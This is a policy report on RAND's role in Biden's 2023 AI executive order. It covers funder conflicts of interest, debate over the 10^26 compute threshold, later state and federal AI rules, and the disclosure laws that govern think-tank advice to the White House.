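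Cruz missed a connection more relevant to the gifts than any of these. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, was also a director of Anthropic. He recommended both of the 2023 gifts to RAND and, according to Open Philanthropy, the April 2024 gift. Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors* reports that Muehlhauser decided to step down to focus on Open Philanthropy, and Plushcap's page of the same title (2024) dates the announcement to 29 May 2024. Anthropic did not say when he had joined, but its president thanked him for help through "our first phase of growth", so he had probably been a director since before the first gift.

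In the fall of 2023, Muehlhauser was a director of Anthropic and was recommending money for RAND, whose president, Matheny, was a trustee over the same company. A director has a legal duty to the company, which is a more immediate tie than a donor's general sympathy, and a trustee's lack of shares does not remove that duty. Open Philanthropy could have avoided this conflict by asking a colleague to handle the grant. The conflict does not mean that Muehlhauser discussed the order with Matheny, and the discretionary terms of the gifts gave him no formal say in what RAND told the White House. Open Philanthropy names a different employee, Trevor Levin, for the August 2024 gift. Muehlhauser recommended another gift in May 2025, a year after leaving Anthropic's board.

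Moskovitz also had a financial interest. He invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. The Washington Examiner calls him a major investor, while the EA Forum's entry on the company says the round was led by Jaan Tallinn, another wealthy supporter of AI safety work. Moskovitz also attended Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer. So when RAND helped with the order, the main donor behind its AI work stood to gain or lose money depending on how the rules affected Anthropic.

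In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth about $500 million, into a nonprofit vehicle. The Washington Examiner reports that he did this to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, and Coacci adds that the vehicle is to reinvest the returns. The transfer came more than a year after the order, so it did not affect his interests in 2023. It also did not fully end the conflict, because although Moskovitz can no longer spend the gains on himself, a rise in Anthropic's value now means more money for the causes he supports, which have included RAND.

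The sums have since become much larger. Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic was expected to be worth billions, according to a New York Times article from 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading (reproduced in part in Jacobine 2026, *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*). He told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety, and he has said publicly that he worries Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control. Smith expects Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, to become one of the two main channels for donations from people who got rich at AI companies. Cruz's phrase about a charitable arm was wrong when he wrote it, but it may describe the grantmaker's future income better than it described the money that went to RAND.

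## Did the compute threshold favor large companies over open-source developers?

The general threshold of 10^26 operations probably did not burden any small or open-source developer while the order was in force, a period of less than 15 months. No open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) seems to have reached it then. Critics had a better case about later years, when cheaper computing would have brought smaller companies above a fixed threshold. They could also have made a better case about biology, where the threshold was 1,000 times lower and at least one startup passed it.

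### The charge and the people who made it

Critics argued that the compute threshold would protect established companies from new competitors. Reporting to the government takes lawyers, engineers and testers, whom large companies already employ but a startup would have to pay for with money meant for its product. Only the largest companies could reach the threshold at first, but critics expected it to apply to startups and open-weight developers as computing got cheaper. They often called this regulatory capture. That also implies that large companies helped shape the rule, but a rule can benefit companies that had no part in shaping it.

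Free-market groups were arguing that AI regulation would favor large companies before Biden signed the order. When Sam Altman of OpenAI called for licenses in May 2023, Americans for Prosperity's *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* objected that compliance costs keep entrepreneurs out. A startup would also have a reason to stay below whatever size triggered the rules. Biden's order did not create a license, so the objection only partly applies to it.

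On the day of the signing, the trade group NetChoice made the same point about the order itself, predicting in *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order* that it would end up "stifling new companies and competitors from entering the marketplace". But NetChoice's own members include established companies such as Meta, Google and Amazon, and Axios noted in *Biden signs AI executive order sparking agency work* (2023) that these three also belonged to industry groups that welcomed the order.

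Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, had a more direct stake because it invested in AI startups. The firm sent Biden a letter of protest three days after he signed the order. According to the Press Herald, the letter's signers included Amjad Masad of Replit, which makes coding tools, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, was unhappy that Washington had been listening to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. "They do not speak for the vast majority of people who have contributed," he said, according to Stars and Stripes (2023).

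Ben Horowitz, the firm's co-founder, went further in an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). He called parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture," citing its approach to open-source software as an example. On open source, however, Biden had only told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models and recommend what to do about them. Horowitz feared what the study would lead to. He also blamed his own side for the result: "Shame on us for not being in the conversation enough in the first round."

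ICLE (2024), a free-market research center, made a similar argument in its comments on that study, warning of capture "that favors incumbents over new entrants".

Some of the large companies' strongest opponents welcomed the order. In December 2023, The Tech Oversight Project (2023) and more than ten progressive groups commended it in a letter to the White House about monopoly in AI. They also asked for further measures to stop Google, Apple, Meta and Amazon from dominating the market. If the order had obviously protected those companies, these groups should have been among the first to object.

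The charge also conflates a company's size with whether it releases its models openly. Meta was one of the richest companies in the world and the leading American developer of open-weight models. It was far more likely than any startup to train an open-weight model above 10^26 operations, and it could easily afford to file a report. An open-weight developer's main worry was that officials who read its test results might press it not to release the model.

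### Matheny and Delangue at the House hearing

Four months before the order, RAND's president answered questions at the House science committee alongside Clement Delangue, a leading advocate of open models who runs Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue*, Delangue (2023) said the company's mission was to "democratize good machine learning". He told the committee that its users had shared more than 200,000 open models, 5,000 of them in the previous week.

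The committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, asked whether Congress should regulate particular uses of AI or AI development in general. Matheny answered that officials may not know the dangerous uses of the largest models in advance, so someone has to test the models themselves. Delangue said AI, like software, is too broad to regulate as a whole, and he wanted rules for the specific fields and uses where the risks are higher.

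Matheny and Delangue disagreed more sharply over releasing models. Matheny wanted mandatory red-teaming before developers released the largest ones, because a developer cannot take a model back once others have downloaded it. Delangue replied that secrecy in research slows the United States more than it slows China. He also argued that openness makes AI safer, since universities, nonprofits and officials can examine an open model and find biases that its makers missed.

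Both arguments can be right, because they concern different dangers. Outside scrutiny lets many people look for flaws that a later version can correct, but it helps much less if a model gives a few malicious users the means to make a weapon. The reporting provisions did not settle the disagreement, since a company could still publish a model that had done badly in tests.

Matheny also said that many AI companies were calling for government oversight because "it's good for their business," a remark that critics could have used against him. He meant that safety standards make customers trust a product, as they had with aircraft and medicines. That trust would benefit the whole industry, including small companies, whereas the capture argument concerns benefits to large companies at the expense of small ones.

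Shahin Farshchi, an investor whose firm had led Hugging Face's latest financing round, pointed to a different barrier to competition, the cost of computing power. The most advanced models cost more than $100 million to train. He said Google and Microsoft invested in startups on condition that the startups spend the money on their investor's computers. Farshchi asked Congress for public computing resources.

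Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, then distinguished licensing, which gives permission, from registration, which only lets officials see what is going on. She found licensing daunting because Congress knew too little to design it and even the makers of large models did not fully understand them. Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard agreed that burdensome licenses would stop students from experimenting, and suggested that any licensing requirement should depend on scale. Biden's order was much closer to registration and included a scale threshold. At the hearing, Delangue did not respond to Matheny's proposal for reports above 10^26 operations.

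### The claim that catastrophic risk crowded out present harms

Chowdhury had a different objection to the attention given to extreme risks. In *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing* (2023), she used the phrase "AI disaster hype" for a mood she had already seen some seven years earlier. When a congressman brought up the film *Terminator*, she answered that such dangers were very far off. She gave examples of harm already happening, such as patients refused medical care because of a badly specified model, and people of color kept off kidney transplant lists by a faulty algorithm. She said that nobody yet had the means to fix these problems and that they should come first.

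The charge is weak as a description of the whole order. Its eight principles included ones on civil rights, workers and consumers, and Axios reported that Representative Yvette Clarke's bill on algorithmic accountability had helped lay the groundwork for its civil rights language. Chilson (2024), in *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, complained that the order was too concerned with bias, fraud and lost jobs to count as a national security measure.

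The criticism is stronger if it is limited to duties on private companies. Section 4.2 required companies to report information about weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control, but it did not require a hospital or an insurer to report a faulty algorithm. Biden mostly relied on agencies to address present harms under existing laws, partly because the Defense Production Act could not easily have supported mandatory reports on transplant lists. Still, officials who wanted to help transplant patients got guidance and studies rather than the compulsory reporting that officials worried about catastrophe secured.

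### What the reports would have cost

Defenders of the threshold could answer the charge of regulatory capture with three facts. The threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or nearly all existing models, as the Commerce Department later wrote. Developers who crossed it had to report to the government but did not have to seek permission. And only a rich company could afford that much training.

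Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would take roughly 69 million chip-hours on leading 2023 chips running at 40% of their peak speed. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $139 million.

Commerce estimated that reporting would take each of 15 companies about 333 hours a year. Even at $500 an hour, that would cost a company about $167,000, roughly 0.1% of the cost of the training, so the paperwork would not have deterred anyone who could afford the training.

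The critics would have become right after about ten years if computing had kept getting cheaper at close to its recent pace. If the price halved every two and a half years, the $139 million run would cost about $35 million after five years and $9 million after ten. The reports would then add about 2% to the cost, still a small share, but many of the companies filing them would not be giants.

The critics would have been right much sooner about biological models. At the same prices, training a model at the biological threshold of 10^23 operations cost about $139,000. If Commerce's separate survey of these developers had taken as many hours, answering it could have cost more than the training.

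Small organizations built biological models that exceeded the order's compute threshold. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, presented ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 operations, ten times the biological threshold. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit, released the weights of Evo 2, a DNA model trained with about twice as many operations. By then Trump had revoked the order, and its reporting requirement had applied only to "companies", so it might not have covered the institute anyway. Andreessen Horowitz and the trade groups paid much more attention to general-purpose AI, but these biological models are the best evidence that a compute threshold could cover small and open developers.

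Chilson identified another way the order could burden a startup. He counted 136 separate tasks for agencies, including 32 guidance documents and 11 proposed regulations, and argued that the order defined AI broadly enough to include much ordinary software. Guidance is officially voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, often cites published best practices against companies, and courts could do the same in lawsuits. A company far below 10^26 operations would have had to follow all this or pay someone to. That complaint is reasonable, but it is about the length of the order, so raising or removing the compute threshold would not have addressed it.

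### Compute as a measure of risk

The mismatch between the order's compute threshold and its definition of a dual-use foundation model also existed outside biology. In its notes on the order, CNAS (2023) gave GPT-4 as an example of the kind of model policymakers had in mind. Yet training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

Researchers disagreed in 2024 over whether compute was a sensible test at all. Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued against it in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, mainly on the grounds that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, fine-tuning and outside tools can improve a model with little extra training compute. So can letting it compute for longer when it answers a question, which a count of training operations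 leaves out. If governments used compute anyway, she wanted a threshold that was updated as the field changed and combined with other measures of risk.

One of Hooker's examples was Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, which outperformed Falcon 180B within a year of Falcon's release. Llama had 22 times fewer parameters, but Meta trained it on far more text, so it used only about five times less compute. Compute was still a somewhat misleading measure of the models' relative capability, but much less so than parameter count.

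Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also from 2024. Heim has worked at RAND and at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began in Oxford. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk. It is still practical to use because a developer knows the figure before training starts, can calculate it with little effort, and cannot easily hide a very large run from the company that supplies the chips. They therefore proposed compute as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do, should then determine which precautions its developer must take.

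This defense fits the order well, because a company that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model only had to tell the government about it. Hooker's objections apply more strongly to laws that impose heavy duties based on compute alone, or that treat every model below the threshold as safe.

Horowitz thought the threshold would be too difficult to enforce. He was probably wrong about the largest training runs, because reaching 10^26 operations takes tens of thousands of chips working for months, and the order required separate reports on clusters of about 100,000 chips. Chilson found that the order's definition of a floating-point operation, one of the two kinds of calculation that count toward the threshold, was closer to Wikipedia's wording than to the engineering standard. This suggests that the drafters were in a hurry, though the difference hardly matters when counting to 10^26.

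Later evidence has strengthened Hooker's case that a compute threshold misses capable models. Researchers at Epoch AI, which collects data on AI training, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for language models to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, by December 2026 a developer could match the performance of a 10^26-operation training run using 2023 methods with about 4 × 10^24 operations. The plausible range for the halving time is five to 14 months, so the reduction could be anywhere from about sevenfold to nearly 200-fold.

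The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from December 2024. That was about one-thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek built its open-weight reasoning model R1 on V3 and released it on 20 January 2025, the day Trump revoked the order. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models of the time.

If small teams can build strong models with little compute, the charge of regulatory capture is weaker, because a high threshold exempts them and applies to the companies that spend the most. Hooker and the investors both criticized the threshold, but Hooker feared that it would miss dangerous models, while the investors feared that it would cover harmless companies.

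Falling hardware prices support the investors instead. Writing for Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) argued in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* that a compute threshold soon becomes outdated and that what now needs a data center will at some point run on a laptop. That point is far off for 10^26 operations, which would take a good laptop more than 300,000 years at perhaps 10^13 operations per second. If laptop speed doubled every two and a half years, it would be over half a century before a laptop could do the job in a month.

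Long before then, though, many ordinary companies could train a model that large in a data center. The threshold covered almost no one in 2023, but in May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about ten notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. The first was probably Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. The current number is uncertain because leading developers rarely publish their training compute.

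Appenzeller and Perault also asked whose compute should count when one company builds on another's model. Startups often fine-tune an open-weight model or use a large model's answers to train a small one, a technique called distillation. In one case they examined, DeepSeek's final round of training on a Meta model probably cost less than $1,000, while all the research behind the two companies' models may have cost about $1 billion. If regulators count all the compute behind a model, a startup that did little training could exceed the threshold. Biden's order did not say how to count. Commerce's 2024 proposal applied the threshold to a single training run, which would have spared such a startup.

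### From the first survey to the revocation

On 29 January 2024, three days after Commerce sent its first survey, the White House announced that the government had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful systems report safety test results and other information. The companies could ask for confidentiality, so outsiders could not check who had answered or whether the answers were useful.

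The rule Commerce proposed in September 2024 is the best indication of how it would have treated smaller companies. The rule's narrower test for clusters is slight evidence against the prediction that officials would let the rule spread to small companies. But Commerce kept the general threshold for models and proposed neither a schedule for raising it nor an exemption for startups. Commerce never finalized the rule.

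The largest open-weight model of 2024 stayed below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1, released that July with 405 billion parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. Meta, whose yearly revenue exceeded $100 billion, would have had to report a successor trained with three times as much compute.

The study that Horowitz had feared also turned out well for open models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency in charge of it, began by requesting public comments. In the request, NTIA acknowledged that "open" had no agreed meaning and that models range from fully closed to fully open. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* collects some of the replies. New America's Open Technology Institute, for example, argued that open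 models could counter the concentration of power in a few companies.

NTIA's July 2024 report advised the government not to restrict the publication of model weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be. It recommended that the government do its own research and hire experts so that it could act if the evidence changed.

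In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani sorted the policies that could affect open models into six groups. They found provisions from five of the groups in the order, none of which required a license. They called the order "good news on paper" but warned that much depended on the details. The details on open weights that the Commerce Department later produced were favorable.

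Trump revoked the reporting provisions in January 2025, before anyone could see how they affected a group of companies above the threshold. The largest known cluster at the time was xAI's, with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips installed in Memphis the previous year. Under Commerce's proposed way of measuring capacity, it would have fallen about 1% short of the limit for clusters. The limit was therefore close to the capacity of a cluster owned by one of the richest men in the world, and far above that of an open-source developer with a few rented machines.

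### The same number in California and New York

State lawmakers kept the threshold of 10^26 operations after the federal government dropped it, but they added criteria based on company size. California's first attempt, SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses the 10^26 threshold.

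SB 53 requires all developers above the threshold to publish certain information about a new model and report serious safety incidents. Only those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, originally used $100 million of spending on compute as its size test. After amendments, it also has a $500 million revenue test. The law firm Pillsbury describes the two states' legislation as part of a wider conflict with the federal government over who should regulate AI.

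| Measure | What brings a model under it | Test of company size | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biology | None | Report to Commerce |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | Full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Publish information and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | $500 million in revenue | Publish safety plans and report incidents |
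| Trump's order, June 2026 | Designation by the head of the National Security Agency | None | Nothing compulsory |

Appenzeller and Perault had asked for revenue tests four months before Newsom signed SB 53. The timing does not show that their firm persuaded anyone, just as the dates of RAND's testimony do not by themselves show that RAND persuaded Biden. But the states did accept the substance of the complaint that a number of operations is a poor measure of whether a company can afford lawyers.

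A revenue test can also miss well-funded companies, because a laboratory can raise billions of dollars from investors and train an enormous model before it sells anything. Such a company can afford safety work and may need to do it, yet it would face only California's lighter requirements. Compute is a rough guide to which models deserve attention, and revenue to which companies can bear the cost.

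California also counts the compute used in later modifications together with that of the original training run. The law could therefore cover a startup that fine-tunes somebody else's very large open-weight model, the case that worried Appenzeller and Perault. The revenue test would still exempt the startup from the heavier duties.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that brought the federal government back into reviewing advanced models. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* attributes the change to models that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

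The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) applies to "covered frontier models" and contains no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. Several agencies were to develop classified tests of how well a model performs in advanced cyber operations, and to determine the score at which it becomes covered. Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* points out that the order gives no fuller definition.

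A developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help the government choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory license.

Trump's order avoids the main defect that Hooker found in compute thresholds. It relies on tests of what a model can do, so a small, efficient model would qualify if it were good enough at hacking. The order is narrower than Biden's, because the tests cover only cyber capabilities and would not identify a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

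A classified test is harder for outsiders to use than a compute threshold. A startup could work out whether Biden's order covered its model by multiplying the number of its chips by their speed and the length of the training run. It cannot run a classified test, so it has to ask the government. A company with cleared staff and regular contacts in Washington will find this easier than a group of volunteers who publish open models. The trusted partners who get early access may also gain an advantage, and the newer order does not say how officials should choose between large and small applicants.

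These questions are difficult to settle because the White House's AI framework is secret, whereas Biden's threshold was public. The administration completed the framework by its deadline of 1 August 2026. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would start to use them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported the same in September. By mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although participation is voluntary on paper. It was still unclear which models the framework covered.

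## Which rules apply when a think tank supplies text to the White House?

No federal law clearly required anyone to tell the public about RAND's help with the order. The closest is the Lobbying Disclosure Act, which covers private communications with White House staff about an executive order. Whether it applied depends on how long RAND's researchers spent on the work and whether an official had asked for it. The laws on advisory committees and charities probably did not apply. The rules for federally funded research centers would matter only if one of RAND's four such centers was involved. In his complaints about RAND, Senator Cruz did not accuse it of breaking any of these laws.

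| Reported conduct | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|
| Testimony to Congress by Matheny and Alstott | None under lobbying law, and the testimony was public anyway |
| Recommendations or drafts sent to the White House | Only if the work passed the thresholds in lobbying law and no exception applied |
| Advice through a federal research center, if there was any | To the agency that sponsors the center, not to the public |
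| Open Philanthropy's gifts | The donor foundation lists its grants in its tax return, but nobody had to link them to the order |
| Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust | None to the public, but possibly to a center's sponsor |

### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act in 1972 to control the many outside groups that advise the executive branch. These groups go by names such as task force, panel and working group (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, 2024, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*). According to the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023), the law applies to a group that the president or an agency has "established or utilized" to obtain advice. Such a committee must file a charter before it meets, announce its meetings, normally hold them in public, and keep detailed minutes. Its members must represent a fair balance of views.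 The public can inspect its papers, which expressly include drafts.

If RAND's team had counted as an advisory committee, anyone could have asked to read its drafts in the fall of 2023, and the White House would have had to include people who disagreed with RAND. The government, not RAND, would have been responsible for meeting these requirements.

The Supreme Court rejected a literal reading of "utilized" in *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989). Such a reading could cover a team at RAND whose advice the White House used. The case was about a committee of the American Bar Association that privately rated possible federal judges for the Justice Department. The majority reasoned that a literal reading would cover almost any organization a president consulted, even his own political party, and that Congress could not have meant this. Three of the eight justices who took part thought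 the law's words did cover the committee, and ruled the same way only because they thought applying the law would interfere with the president's power to appoint judges.

RAND has closer ties to the government than the bar association does, which weakens the comparison. The Supreme Court thought Congress had added "utilized" to include groups that quasi-public organizations form for agencies, and RAND runs four research centers with federal money. But in *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the law did not cover an expert panel that a private contractor had set up for the Food and Drug Administration, because the contractor chose and ran the panel. A team that RAND picked and managed would be in a similar position.

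The same appeals court added another test in *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), a case about the health care task force led by Hillary Clinton. The law applies when officials ask people for advice as a group, not as individuals. The group normally needs an organized structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose. Several RAND researchers who each sent comments to an official would not meet this test.

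The Federal Advisory Committee Act might have applied if the White House had put RAND staff on a standing panel with other outsiders to agree on text for Section 4. Even then, under a 2005 ruling about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, the act would not have covered the panel if officials also sat on it and the outsiders had no vote or veto. No account of the order describes such a panel.

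Biden used formal committees for other advice. On 29 September 2023, a month before he signed the AI order, he renewed 37 of them, including the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He could have sent the reporting provisions to such a committee and received outside advice in public, but this would probably have taken longer than he wanted.

### The Lobbying Disclosure Act

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires organizations to register if their staff do enough lobbying. It defines a lobbying contact as a communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about matters that include the "formulation, modification, or adoption" of an executive order. An organization whose own employees lobby for it counts as its own client, so RAND's communications could have counted as lobbying contacts even without an outside client.

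Everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, however junior, is a covered official. In the departments, the law covers mainly senior officials and political appointees. An email from RAND about the compute threshold could therefore be a lobbying contact if it went to a White House assistant, but not if it went to a career analyst at the Commerce Department.

The law exempts testimony to Congress and published material, so it does not cover RAND's public proposals. It also exempts comments sent to the official named in a Federal Register notice. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security used this kind of open process in July 2023. Communications required by a federal contract are exempt too, which could include advice a RAND center had to give a government client.

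For RAND's private help, the most important exception is for written answers to a covered official's request for "specific information", so it matters whether RAND was responding to requests, as its spokesperson said. If a White House aide asked how many operations the largest existing models had used, an emailed answer would be exempt, but the same answer over the phone would not. A proposal that RAND sent without a request would not be exempt either.

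The rules are less clear about what would happen if an aide asked RAND to write a section of the order. RAND would be responding in writing to a request, but proposed legal text is arguably a recommendation, not "specific information". The spokesperson's statement doesn't settle this, because the spokesperson didn't describe the requests or say whether RAND replied in writing.

A contact that fits no exception does not by itself require registration. An employee becomes a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months, or about 13 of 65 working days. Research and preparation count toward the 20% if the researcher intended them for use in lobbying contacts when doing the work. A study of compute thresholds that RAND had finished for another purpose would not count, even if someone later sent it to the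 White House.

To trigger registration, RAND would also have had to spend more than $14,000 on lobbying in a quarter, which is the statute's $10,000 threshold adjusted for inflation as of 2023. If a researcher cost RAND $1,000 a day, three weeks (15 working days) of writing and discussing drafts would have cost $15,000 and could have triggered registration. Two days spent on a page of suggestions would have cost only $2,000. The difference between Politico's "substantial" drafts and RAND's "initial recommendations" could therefore matter legally.

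Registration would have given critics only some of the information they might want. Quarterly reports list the lobbyists, the agencies they contacted and the issues they raised, including specific executive actions where practicable, but not the text a lobbyist supplied or the names of the officials who received it.

RAND would probably not have had to name Open Philanthropy in the lobbying register either. A registrant must name an outside organization only if that organization pays more than $5,000 a quarter toward the lobbying and actively helps to plan, supervise or control it. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend the 2023 gifts, and no source reports that it directed RAND's work on the order.

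An official could have asked RAND directly about its interests. A provision in the U.S. Code (2010) requires anyone who makes an oral lobbying contact to state, if the official asks, whether they are registered and who their client is. A RAND researcher speaking for RAND could truthfully have named RAND as the client and said nothing more.

### Tax law on charities

RAND is a charity under Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so attempts to influence legislation may not be a substantial part of its activities. The code defines legislation as action by Congress, state legislatures, local councils and similar bodies, or by voters in a referendum. This definition doesn't cover executive orders, so RAND could have spent months drafting the order without any of that work counting toward its lobbying limit, unless the real purpose was to shape a bill.

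Lobbying law and tax law treat RAND's activities in nearly opposite ways. When Alstott urged a Senate subcommittee to support new legal requirements, the Lobbying Disclosure Act exempted his testimony, but tax law could count it as an attempt to influence legislation. Tax law has an exception for technical advice that a committee requests in writing. Even if that exception didn't apply, a few appearances before Congress would be a tiny part of the work of an organization as large as RAND.

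Charities can choose to have the tax authorities judge their lobbying by how much they spend on it, with a limit that cannot exceed $1 million a year, instead of by the vague test of whether it is "substantial". Section 1610 of the lobbying statute lets a charity that reports its spending this way use the tax definitions of lobbying for its contacts with the executive branch. If RAND made this choice and used those definitions, its advice to the White House about an executive order would not count as lobbying, however long it took and whoever suggested it. RAND's annual tax return would show whether it had made the choice.

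The tax rules also let outsiders trace the gifts. A charity like RAND can withhold its donors' names from the public copy of its return, but a private foundation must list its grants. If Moskovitz and Tuna had given the money personally, the public might never have learned of it from tax records.

A private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying on legislation. This restriction does not cover executive orders either, so a foundation could lawfully have paid RAND specifically to help write one.

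### The rules for federal research centers

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, organizations such as RAND get access to government employees, facilities and sensitive data that an ordinary contractor would not have. In return, they must be objective, independent and free from organizational conflicts of interest, and must fully disclose their affairs to the agency that sponsors them. The agency does not have to make this information public.

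These duties apply to the center and not automatically to everything its parent organization does. The regulation allows a center to be an "identifiable separate operating unit" of a larger body. *Part 35* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's old and new wording, shows that the version in force in 2023 required a center to disclose its affairs "as an FFRDC" (federally funded research and development center). Centers also may not compete with companies for most federal contracts, but that ban does not apply to the parent's other operations. A government rewrite of the regulation in 2025 kept these main features.

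The regulation therefore does not cover gift-funded work that RAND does outside the four centers. The drafts probably fell outside it if Alstott's technology and security center produced them with money from Matheny's discretionary fund. A donor who paid for specific work inside a federal center would be a "nonsponsor" under the regulation. The center's agreement with its agency would have to state whether the center could accept such work and under what procedures, and the duty of independence would apply.

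Gifts to RAND could still matter to a center's work for the government. Under federal contracting rules, an organizational conflict of interest can arise from an organization's other activities or relationships. No source reports that a center advised on the order. If RAND's center for the Department of Homeland Security had advised the department on Section 4 while RAND's president was an Anthropic trustee and Open Philanthropy was paying for related research, the department would have had reason to consider whether those ties could affect the center's impartiality. The regulation would not necessarily have forbidden the work.

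The answer could depend partly on which part of RAND employed the researchers, which account paid for their time, and whether they used information obtained through a federal center. A researcher who divides the week between a center and a gift-funded project can easily record the hours separately, but will still know what a government client disclosed. Under the regulation, a center should not use privileged information to compete with private companies. The regulation does not directly address a researcher who uses general knowledge from government work to give free advice to another part of the government.

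### When the public could see the drafts

Papers that the president's staff receive as part of their work are presidential records, so any draft that RAND emailed to a White House aide should be one. Biden's records become open to Freedom of Information Act requests on 20 January 2030, according to the Biden Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, although the library may release some earlier.

A request on that date might not produce the drafts. Before leaving office, a president can restrict six categories of records for up to 12 years, or until 20 January 2037 in Biden's case. One category covers confidential advice between the president and his advisers, or among the advisers. RAND's drafts would fit it only if RAND's staff count as advisers, which is debatable because they worked outside the government. The former and sitting presidents also get notice before a release and can claim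 executive privilege.

The process can be slow. In January 2026, the National Archives (2026) notified Trump's lawyers that it planned to release 96 emails from Biden's time as vice president, which had ended nine years earlier.

The 2030 date also depends on a lawsuit. On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional, according to American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026). American Oversight warned that the Trump administration's position could block access to documents from "current and past administrations", which would include Biden's. The group is a watchdog that is suing to defend the law, so it has an interest in stressing the danger.

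In May, federal judge John Bates found the Presidential Records Act likely constitutional and ordered White House staff to comply with it (Roll Call, *Judge rules that Trump cannot ignore Presidential Records Act*, 2026). The administration appealed, and the appeals judges sharply questioned Trump's argument that presidents own their records (Hallas, *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*, 2026). The National Archives already has custody of Biden's records, so they are safer than those of a president still in office, but a ruling against the law would put the public's right to request them in doubt.

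The Freedom of Information Act applies to the Departments of Commerce and Homeland Security, and to two offices close to the president, the Office of Management and Budget and the White House science office. If one of them received RAND's text while officials were working on the order, a requester could ask for it now, without waiting until 2030. RAND is a private organization, so the law does not cover the copies in its own files.

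An agency might refuse to release a RAND draft on the ground that it was part of the agency's internal deliberations. Courts have sometimes extended this protection to advice from outside consultants. But in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court denied it for documents from Native American tribes because they had been arguing for their own interests, in the form of claims to water. An agency would therefore have a stronger case for withholding the drafts if RAND was a neutral expert answering a request than if it was pressing an agenda. RAND's own account of its role would help the agency's case.

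Congress does not have to wait five years for White House records. The Presidential Records Act gives each chamber and its committees access to records within their jurisdiction if they need the information for their work and cannot get it elsewhere, though a president can still claim privilege. In his letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, Cruz based his request on the committee's authority over "science, engineering, and technology research and development." The same authority could support a request to the National Archives for RAND's drafts.

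A Senate committee can also subpoena RAND directly, and it would not have to show that RAND had broken a law.

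## Was it expert advice, lobbying or regulatory capture?
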